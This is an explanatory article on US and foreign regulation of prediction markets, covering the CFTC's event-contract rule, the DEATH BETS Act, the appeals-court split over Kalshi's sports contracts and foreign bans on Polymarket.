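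The rule takes effect 60 days after it appears in the Federal Register, in February 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the 2011 wording remains in force. A federal appeals court relied on that wording when it ruled against Kalshi in the company's dispute with Nevada. Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann of Milbank, has written to the judges that the new rule makes their reading of the old one "moot", according to *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026).

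### A game, an injury and an air strike

The new test, the old regulation and a bill that the Senate passed in November treat three familiar kinds of contract very differently.

| Contract | 2011 regulation, read literally | December 4 rule | DEATH BETS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team wins a professional match | Banned as gaming | Involves gaming, but the CFTC is unlikely to bar it | Not covered |
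| A named player gets injured | Banned as gaming | Contrary to the public interest | Not covered |
| The US strikes a named country by a set date | Banned if a strike counts as war | The CFTC decides, if a strike counts as war | Banned |

The rule treats sports contracts on the result of a match differently from those on smaller events within it. Havemann's letter quotes the rule's description of many sports contracts as "unlikely to be found to be contrary to the public interest", including those on the "aggregated outcomes" of professional or college events. This applies especially where the result is easy to verify and the exchange watches for suspicious trading, bars some people from trading and works with the sport's governing body. By his account, contracts on player injuries, referees' decisions, fights, discrete actions by particular participants and games below college level are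 contrary to the public interest. Sieroty adds that the rule prohibits contracts on games of chance such as slot machines.

A player can fake an injury alone, while fixing a match usually takes more people or more effort. Suppose "yes" shares on a reserve player missing Sunday's game cost 10 cents. He or a friend buys 5,000 for $500, he complains of a sore hamstring and misses the game, and the shares pay $5,000. No doctor can easily prove that the pain wasn't real. A team doctor or physiotherapist could make the same money from a genuine injury by trading before the club announces it.

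Where the new rule draws the line on match results has little to do with whether a contract helps businesses manage risk. A bar near a stadium could use a contract on the local team to offset a poor season, but few customers trade to hedge such risks. Lincoln objected in 2010 that sports contracts would be used for gambling, and the new rule doesn't really address that objection. It instead favours exchanges that keep the gambling honest and well supervised.

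Money may partly explain the choice. According to Gayed, the text of the rule puts trading in sports contracts at about $6 billion in December 2025, across 1.55 million customer accounts. Sieroty, citing a note by the investment bank Macquarie, reports that by November 2026 sport made up $11.7 billion of Kalshi's $20.1 billion in volume. A ban on match results would have removed more than half the business of Kalshi, the largest exchange, while a ban on injury contracts should cost it far less.

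The contract on a military strike does badly on all three of the June factors. Its price gives the public some information, but the most valuable part, the date, tends to arrive too late to be useful. The people who plan the operation have the best information, and a few of them can also bring it about or delay it. An exchange could block a team's players from betting on their own match because the league can supply their names. The Pentagon can hardly send an exchange a list of everyone who knows about a secret attack, because the list would reveal that an attack was planned.

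Contracts on military conflict are easier to justify when they cover longer periods. An estimate of the chance that two countries will be at war by the end of next year is useful to shipping companies and insurers, and an insider who knows about tonight's mission has less of an advantage over other traders. A sensible rule might therefore allow some of these contracts and ban those with deadlines a few days or weeks away. A regulator deciding case by case could make that distinction, which would be lost if the law banned or allowed the whole subject.

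Besides the special rule, the CFTC could stop a strike contract under the requirement that exchanges list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". A contract probably fails that standard when one person can order the event. But the same argument would apply to many ordinary political contracts, such as one on whether the president will sign a bill, so the CFTC may be reluctant to use it.

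### The DEATH BETS Act

On November 19, 2026, the Senate passed the Discouraging Exploitative Assassination, Tragedy, and Harm Betting in Event Trading Systems Act. It was the first bill aimed at prediction markets to pass either chamber, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, sponsored the bill.

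The bill would stop registered exchanges from listing contracts that reference terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. Clearinghouses couldn't accept them either. Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026) describes the ban as covering contracts that "expressly" reference such activities. The ban would apply without a public-interest test or 90-day review by the CFTC. Sport would stay under the special rule, although Grigera Naón reports that separate proposals target it.

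A ban that names US military operations would settle most disputes about what counts as war. Nobody would have to decide whether one night of bombing was a war or whether special forces had "invaded" Venezuela, because a contract on either event would be about a US military operation. A strike by another country might still raise the question, since an exchange could argue that a single Israeli air raid, for example, is neither a US operation nor a war.

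The bill's main weakness is that exchanges could avoid the ban by rewording a contract. "Maduro out by January 31" doesn't mention a military operation, so it appears to fall outside the ban, and it probably falls outside the CFTC's definition of "involves" too. An exchange could also offer a contract on whether an aviation authority will close the airspace over Tehran tonight. A soldier who knew about a planned strike would find that contract nearly as useful as one on the strike itself, but its rules wouldn't need to mention war.

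The ban could also catch contracts that do little harm. A contract on whether two countries will sign a ceasefire this year would probably have to mention the war, but its price could help aid agencies and shipping companies plan, and anyone holding "yes" shares would be hoping for peace. The ban's treatment of death will also need care, because courts may have to decide whether a contract on a leader leaving office references death if its rules cover what happens when the leader dies. An exchange would want a clear rule on this to avoid another dispute like the one over Kalshi's Khamenei contract.

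Neither problem makes the ban a mistake. A simple rule will miss some harmful contracts and stop some useful ones, and the CFTC could still use the special rule against an exchange that had plainly reworded a bet on war. The bill's advantage is that it doesn't depend on who runs the agency, so people who think bets on air strikes are dangerous wouldn't have to rely on the next chairman's view of the public interest. The CFTC refused election contracts twice and proposed to ban them altogether, but then withdrew the proposal and exempted elections from its definition of gaming.

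A more serious limit is that the ban covers only registered exchanges and clearinghouses. It would apply to Kalshi and Polymarket US but not to Polymarket's international exchange, where traders using the suspicious wallets bet on the February strike on Iran. Existing law already lets the CFTC pursue the international exchange for serving Americans without registering, as it did in 2022, but the agency would need evidence of American customers. The ban would give Americans who wanted to bet on a war more reason to reach that exchange through a VPN, and the exchange would know less about them than Kalshi does.

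The ban may still be worth having. It would keep these contracts away from millions of people who use ordinary US apps, and it would reduce the money an insider could win. It would also stop registered exchanges from copying a profitable product of their offshore rival. But it probably wouldn't prevent another case like the alleged bets on Iran.

Curtis's office described the Senate's approval as unanimous, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Sen. Curtis applauds Senate passage of bills* (2026). The Senate passed the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, but any senator could have objected to taking the bill out of committee and none did. The bill then went to the House, according to Tupikova's *Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act on War and Death Contracts* (2026). It will become law only if the House passes it and either the president approves it or Congress overrides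 a veto.

### Who wants the CFTC to decide

Selig describes the December rule as a "durable, transparent framework" that lets honest markets grow while the agency examines the contracts that worried Congress. In his June statement on the proposal, published by Mondo Visione, he argued more broadly that American derivatives markets have succeeded because regulators apply lasting principles to new products. The June proposal adds that event contracts let people protect themselves against risks that no other financial product covers, and that their prices provide useful information.

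The evidence for the information argument is good, but it is strongest for contracts that hardly anyone wants to ban. The proposal quotes research by Diercks, Katz and Wright on Kalshi's forecasts of scheduled economic announcements, such as interest rate decisions and inflation figures. Fan and colleagues found that prices a day ahead were much less accurate for unscheduled geopolitical events. The CFTC can reasonably cite Kalshi's record on interest rates to defend economic contracts, but that record provides little evidence about the value of a contract on whether a country will be bombed this week.

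Exchanges have reason to prefer case-by-case review because a contract stays legal until the agency acts, which it rarely does. Havemann also argues that the new rule supports Kalshi's case against the states, because an official statement that most sports contracts are acceptable makes them look more like ordinary financial products.

The trading firms that post many of the standing offers also broadly support the approach. PTG (2026), which represents such firms, said in its July letter that it was pleased the proposal reflected several principles it had put forward in April. These firms would benefit from clear rules because they can't easily commit money to contracts that a regulator might cancel.

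*CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue* (Marquez, 2026) reports "fierce opposition" to the June proposal from gaming and financial interests. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations* lists Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, which bans gambling, among the most vocal critics. State officials argue that Kalshi and Polymarket sell sports betting under another name. A ban on war contracts wouldn't satisfy these critics, who object mainly to sports contracts, and it wouldn't cost the exchanges much. That may be one reason the DEATH BETS Act got through the Senate before any bill on sports contracts.

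Casinos and state governments also have a financial interest in restricting a competitor, and Kalshi has one in staying open. Either side could still be right, but these interests are a reason to give the market data more weight than the parties' statements about the public good.

### Barring officials and recording names

Congress could also allow the contracts but forbid some people to trade them. The Senate did this in the spring for senators and their staff. After the Maduro raid, Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill covering elected federal officials, political appointees and executive branch employees. It would bar them from trading contracts on government policy or political outcomes if they had material nonpublic information or could reasonably obtain it through their jobs. Senators Jeff Merkley and Amy Klobuchar, both Democrats, have proposed banning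 the president, the vice president and members of Congress from trading event contracts at all.

The Eddie Murphy rule already covers federal employees who trade on government secrets, but the bills would make cases easier to prove. Under Torres's bill, prosecutors would need to show only that an official had a secret or could easily have got it, not that the official had relied on it. Under a complete ban, they wouldn't need to show that a secret was involved, so it wouldn't help an official to argue, as Van Dyke's lawyers do, that the information was already in the newspapers.

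A ban on officials would also leave useful contracts open to everyone else. It would place little burden on honest officials, since few people need to bet on their own employer's decisions. The obvious way around the ban is to tip off a friend, as the Israeli air force officer allegedly did. The tip may break other laws, but investigators would again have to prove who knew what, and when.

Any such ban depends on knowing who is trading. The CFTC's reporting rule of November 23, 2026, should help. It applies to "fully collateralized" contracts, in which traders put up the whole possible payment in advance and so cannot lose more than that. Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes the rule as an alternative set of data reporting requirements for these contracts. According to Tupikova, the contracts will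 follow the reporting system for futures from January 29, 2027, and exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities.

Suppose a Senate aide buys 3,000 shares on Kalshi and 3,000 more on Polymarket US in a contract on the same vote. Each exchange sees only its own half of the position. If both have recorded the aide's identity in a form that investigators can match, the CFTC can combine the halves and compare the name with a list of Senate staff. The CFTC would still need someone to supply an up-to-date list, which wouldn't include relatives such as the aide's brother. The reporting rule also doesn't help identify the owners of wallets on Polymarket's international exchange.

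## States and countries that treat the contracts as gambling

A customer at the Caesars sportsbook in Las Vegas can bet that the Raiders will win a football game by more than 7.5 points. On Kalshi, the same customer can buy a contract that pays out if they do. Caesars needs a Nevada gambling licence to take the bet. Kalshi argues that it doesn't need one because its contracts are swaps traded on an exchange that the CFTC supervises. The Ninth Circuit made this comparison in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), where it sided with Nevada less than five months after another federal appeals court had sided with Kalshi.

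### When federal law displaces state law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a doctrine called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption if Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, or if a state law conflicts with a federal one. A conflict exists if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

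The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on a designated contract market. Kalshi, which runs such a market, argues that its contracts are swaps and that "exclusive" leaves no role for state gambling regulators.

Ohio disputed the second claim. Its solicitor general, Mathura Sridharan, told the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that the phrase only keeps out other federal regulators. She called it "a really weird way to say preemption" because the Act uses much clearer language elsewhere, InGame reported.

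The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading even though it ruled for Nevada. The Act protects the powers of state regulators "except as hereinabove provided", and the judges reasoned that this exception would be pointless if the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction didn't displace the states. They concluded that a state can't regulate a swap on a federal exchange, such as one on interest rates or the weather. Nevada won because the court didn't think a bet on the Raiders was a swap.

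### The Third Circuit's ruling for Kalshi

In 2025, New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts in the state and threatened legal action. The state's constitution restricts betting on college sport, and violations can bring criminal penalties and fines of up to $100,000. On April 6, 2026, the Third Circuit voted 2–1 in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* to keep in place an order that stops New Jersey from enforcing those laws against Kalshi.

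Judge Porter, who wrote the opinion, applied the literal definition of a swap, which requires only that the event be "associated with" a potential economic consequence. The majority held that a match meets this definition because it can affect sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local communities. New Jersey wanted the court to require a connection with a financial instrument or measure, but the Act contains no such requirement.

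The majority then defined the field Congress had taken over as trading on federally registered exchanges, rather than gambling, which the states have regulated for most of the country's history. Congress put the CFTC in charge of that trading in 1974 to replace a patchwork of state rules. The majority also found a conflict with federal law, because state bans would bring the patchwork back.

Judge Roth, dissenting, thought the majority had let Kalshi turn gambling into futures trading by renaming it. She accepted that sports contracts "fit comfortably" within the literal definition of a swap. But the Act makes it illegal for ordinary people to trade swaps outside a registered exchange, so on a literal reading anyone who bets elsewhere, even on a neighbour's ping-pong match, may be committing a felony. She would have ruled for New Jersey without deciding what a swap is, because she thought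 courts should presume that Congress leaves traditional state powers alone unless it clearly says otherwise.

The majority answered that Congress had let the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission refine the definition, so the agencies could exclude such far-fetched cases. This answer is weak for bets at Caesars, because they are an ordinary and very large business.

The ruling is also only preliminary. Kalshi was asking for temporary protection while its lawsuit continues, and in the Third Circuit it had to show only a "reasonable chance" of winning, which can be less than 50%.

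### The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Nevada

On August 28, 2026, all three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that sports contracts are probably not swaps. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion started from the ordinary meaning of "event", under which the World Series is an event but the Dodgers' winning it is the result of one. Judge Kenneth Lee added that few people would call the New York Mets' latest loss an "event".

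This distinction is weak, and it is the court's weakest argument. Some dictionaries define an event as an outcome, though others call that usage archaic, and a contract on whether a team will win can easily be described as one on whether a victory will occur.

The judges read "associated with" to mean that the economic consequence must be inherent in the event, not just something that may follow from it, because otherwise nearly everything would qualify. Most of the surrounding definition concerns interest rates, currencies, securities and other financial measures. If Kalshi's contract on the Raiders is a swap, a bet on them at Caesars is one too, and every American sportsbook's customers are breaking the law. Nelson thought it implausible that Congress had done this in a law written to reform Wall Street after the 2008 financial crisis. Courts also expect Congress to speak clearly when it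 gives an agency power over a question of great economic and political importance, and Americans bet almost $150 billion on sport in 2024.

Kalshi's own statements hurt its case. It had advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states". In 2024, while defending its election contracts, it had told another appeals court that Congress did not want sports betting on derivatives markets. Sport made up more than 90% of its trades in 2025 and brought in 95% of its revenue.

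| Question | Third Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Can the result of a game be an "event"? | Yes | Probably not |
| How close must the economic consequence be? | A potential effect on sponsors or broadcasters is enough | It must be inherent in the event |
| What is the state trying to regulate? | Trading on a federal exchange | Gambling |
| What about ordinary bets elsewhere? | Federal agencies can exclude them from the definition | They show that Kalshi's definition is too broad |
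| What does the special rule do? | Lets the CFTC ban gaming contracts if it chooses | The CFTC used it to ban them in 2011 |

The Third Circuit saw the special rule as evidence that Congress expected some gaming contracts to trade on federal exchanges and left the decision about them to the CFTC. The Ninth Circuit relied on the CFTC's 2011 ban on gaming contracts. It held that the agency's failure to enforce the ban didn't make the contracts lawful or stop Nevada from acting.

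Lee was uneasy about this part because the word "may" in the special rule seems to allow some gaming contracts. If no contract on a game can be a swap, it is hard to see why the rule mentions "gaming". He left the question open because the 2011 ban was still in force. The CFTC's December 4 rule will replace that ban, which removes one of the court's two grounds. But the other ground, that sports bets are not swaps, doesn't depend on the regulation, so the CFTC can't remove it by approving sports bets.

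Another part of the definition of a swap may still help Kalshi. Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps?* points out that the judges left open whether sports contracts are "commonly known to the trade as a swap". To argue that they are, Kalshi would have to explain why it has so often called them bets.

### Two more losses

In September 2026, the Sixth Circuit became the third appeals court to rule, and it also ruled against Kalshi. In February, a trial judge in the circuit had protected Kalshi from Tennessee's gambling laws, but in March another refused to protect it from Ohio's. The appeals court refused in April to protect Kalshi during the appeal, calling the preemption arguments "largely in equipoise (if not favoring Ohio)", according to Law360 (2026).

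Kalshi often says that it differs from a bookmaker because its customers trade with each other. Tennessee's lawyer, Aaron Bernard, answered this at the Sixth Circuit by comparing the contracts to parimutuel betting, InGame reported. Racegoers who bet this way also bet against each other, because their stakes go into a pool that pays the winners, and states regulate it as gambling.

In mid-November, the Fourth Circuit also refused to protect Kalshi from Maryland's gambling laws (CBS News, *Kalshi loses appeal to prevent Maryland from enforcing state gambling laws*), making the count three to one against the company. The panel was divided, and the two judges who sided with Maryland did so for different reasons (Tupikova, 2026, *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland*). Maryland clearly won, but these divisions make the ruling a less clear guide for other courts.

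### What the rulings mean for news contracts

These cases are mostly about sport, and a court could easily rule differently on elections. Nevada had also ordered Kalshi to stop offering election contracts, but the Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether those are swaps. It sent the question back to the trial judge in a footnote because he hadn't considered it.

Under the Third Circuit's reading, nearly every news contract is a swap, because almost any news event could have an economic effect on someone. The Ninth Circuit's reading would make only some of them swaps.

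- **An interest rate decision** is a swap on almost any reading, because the event is itself a financial measure.
- **An air strike or the fall of a government** either happens or doesn't, so it fits the word "event" better than a football score does. A court would still have to find that the economic consequence is inherent. That seems likely for the removal of a government in an oil-producing country and less likely for a strike on an empty training camp.
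- **An election winner** looks like the result of a game, but it affects taxes and public spending far more directly than a match affects hotel bookings. This is probably the closest case.
- **A word in a speech** would usually fail, unless the speaker is, say, the head of a central bank talking about inflation.

Oddly, states could then ban bets on whether a politician will say a particular word, while the contracts most likely to attract soldiers with classified information would stay under federal control. The DEATH BETS Act would ban many of those federally controlled contracts if it became law.

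A win for the states could also make insiders harder to punish, since most of the charges against Van Dyke require his contracts to be swaps. But if prosecutors are right that the Maduro contracts qualify as swaps even under the Sixth Circuit's test, a court can treat football contracts as gambling and still let the CFTC pursue people who trade on government secrets. That seems the best result available under the law's current wording, though it leaves unclear the status of mention markets and contracts on a company's search data.

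Polymarket's legal position also depends on whether a news contract is a swap. If it is, offering it to ordinary Americans outside a registered exchange breaks federal law, which helps the CFTC act against the company's international exchange. If it isn't, the company would have a better defence against the CFTC but would face the gambling laws of 50 states.

### Lawsuits, felony charges and the Supreme Court

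The CFTC has taken Kalshi's side. On May 5, 2026, at the request of the CFTC and the Justice Department, a judge in Arizona blocked that state from enforcing its gambling laws, the first time the federal government itself had won such an order, according to Law360. The CFTC has since sued Utah and Louisiana. The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026) reports that the agency has also pushed registered exchanges to ease their geographic restrictions.

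Kalshi has long claimed that it can't obey both state and federal law, because federal rules require it to give traders "impartial access" to its market. The Ninth Circuit wasn't persuaded. Nevada's licensed operators already use software to keep out customers in other places, and the trial judge had found no evidence that the CFTC would punish an exchange for obeying state law. If the CFTC now demands access in every state, Kalshi can point to a real conflict, though one its regulator created during the litigation.

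In October 2026 the CFTC proposed to write event contracts into the definition of a swap. A 2024 Supreme Court decision ended courts' deference to agencies' views of unclear statutes, but it also recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency the power to define a term. Congress told the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to "further define" swaps. A definition adopted under that power would deserve more weight than a legal brief. It would still have to stay within the statute, and judges who think Congress never meant to include sports bets are unlikely to let an agency add them.

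Utah has gone furthest among the states. In late October its prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company, according to Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. The order of events may matter because federal courts usually refuse to interrupt a state prosecution at the defendant's request but are more willing to hear a case that the federal government brings. The founders can also raise preemption as a defence in the Utah courts. A criminal case puts much more pressure on a company than a letter from a gaming board because its executives face personal punishment, in this case even though one federal appeals court has found that states probably cannot regulate the business.

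New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on September 2 to settle the matter (Law360's *NJ Urges Justices To Resolve Kalshi Sports Betting Split*). Later that month the court had three petitions before it, and 39 states support Supreme Court review. They include Utah and Alabama as well as California and New York, so this isn't a simple partisan dispute. Former senator Blanche Lincoln joined a brief supporting Kalshi in the Third Circuit, although she had objected to sports contracts in 2010.

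The choice of petition could affect how much the justices decide. Garman warns in *The Preemption Gap In Prediction Market High Court Petitions* that one of the three petitions wouldn't let them consider express preemption, which would leave the dispute only partly resolved. That petition is probably New Jersey's, since the Third Circuit relied only on field and conflict preemption.

On December 7 Kalshi asked the Supreme Court to reject New Jersey's petition for now. Kalshi accepts that the appeals courts disagree (ReadWrite, *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait*, 2026), but says the lower courts should consider the CFTC's new rules first (Tupikova, *Kalshi Tells Supreme Court New Jersey Petition Is Premature*, 2026). Those rules explicitly put sports contracts under federal jurisdiction, according to Yang's *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction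 Markets Case*.

Kalshi has a fair point about the 2011 ban, which will soon disappear, but a weaker one about the word "swap", which Congress wrote and which four appeals courts have now had before them. Delay would also help Kalshi by keeping its protection in New Jersey in place. It could push a decision past the Supreme Court's current term, since the justices usually stop adding cases to that term in January.

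The Ninth Circuit's ruling against Kalshi in the Nevada case was on hold in September while the full court considered whether to rehear it, according to *Kalshi's En Banc Petition Freezes the Ninth Circuit Ruling for Football Season* (Tupikova, 2026). The hold also delayed the ruling's effect in Arizona, Montana and California.

### Portugal's order against Polymarket

Governments outside the United States can regulate the contracts without deciding whether they are swaps under American law. Portugal held the first round of a presidential election on January 18, 2026. Press reports put trading on the race on Polymarket at more than €100 million, including about €4 million in the hours before broadcasters released their projections. Portugal's gambling regulator, SRIJ, then gave Polymarket 48 hours to stop serving users in Portugal.

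The late bets looked suspicious because pollsters and journalists see exit poll figures before the public does, but trading normally surges on an election evening, and turnout figures and rumours were also circulating. The regulator didn't need to find out whether anyone had cheated, because the whole market was illegal. Portuguese law lets licensed companies take bets on sport but bans anyone from taking bets on politics.

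This makes gambling law quick to apply, while the American cases against alleged insiders have taken months and may fail over the meaning of one word. But gambling law does not punish anyone for trading on secret information. If someone at a polling firm did leak the exit poll, the order to block the website did not take away that person's winnings.

### France, the United Kingdom and Singapore

France's national gambling regulator began examining Polymarket in November 2024, soon after the French trader Théo won his bets on Donald Trump. French law lets private companies offer only sports betting, horse-race betting and poker online. Polymarket responded by blocking bets from France.

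Britain allows betting on politics, and licensed companies have offered it for decades. Its Gambling Commission treats a market where customers bet against each other as a betting exchange, which needs a licence. Polymarket could therefore apply to offer political betting in Britain, which it can't legally do in Portugal, if it accepted British rules on checking customers and protecting them from harm.

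Singapore's Gambling Regulatory Authority blocked Polymarket's website in January 2025. Customers also face penalties under Singapore's law, and anyone who gambles with an unlicensed operator risks a fine of up to S$10,000 and six months in prison.

| Country | Legal ground | How the block works |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Nobody may take bets on politics | The regulator orders the company to leave |
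| France | The law allows only certain kinds of online betting | The company refuses bets from French addresses |
| United Kingdom | Taking bets without a licence is a crime | The company keeps British customers out |
| Singapore | Operator and customer both break the law | Internet providers block the site |

A VPN can defeat any of these blocks. Checking passports would work much better. Good figures on evasion are scarce because successful evaders appear to be in another country. The best-known example may be Van Dyke, who allegedly placed his bets years after Polymarket had closed its international exchange to Americans.

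### Do bans protect users?

People who oppose bans argue that they push customers towards venues with less oversight. Whether this makes a ban harmful depends on how many people leave and how much worse off the others become. Suppose a share *s* of users stop betting, and those who carry on elsewhere lose *k* times as much as before. Total losses fall if

(1 − *s*) × *k* < 1.

If 80% of users stop betting, a ban reduces total losses unless the remaining users lose more than five times as much as before. If only 30% stop, it no longer reduces losses once the rest lose about 43% more. Most people on these platforms bet small amounts, and many would probably not bother with a VPN and a crypto wallet to bet $10 on an election. So a ban could well protect the average user even if it is easy to evade.

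Blocking access does much less to stop insiders, because someone who knows the date of an air strike has a strong incentive to spend ten minutes getting around the block.

The argument that bans push customers to less supervised exchanges is also stronger for Kalshi than for Polymarket's international exchange. If Nevada shuts out Kalshi, a customer who wants to bet on a war may move from an exchange that checks customers' identities to one that mostly doesn't. Portugal banned Polymarket, which was already the less supervised exchange. The ban may have sent some people to even more obscure websites, but none of them could match Polymarket's trading volume on a Portuguese election.

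Political betting is legal in Britain. In 2024 several people close to the Conservative government allegedly bet on the date of the general election before the prime minister announced it. Because bookmakers know who their customers are, the Gambling Commission could trace the bets to named accounts. In April 2025 it charged 15 people with offences under the Gambling Act, which makes cheating at gambling a crime. Licensing didn't prevent the bets, but because the law treats them as gambling, prosecutors won't have to prove to a jury that they were swaps.
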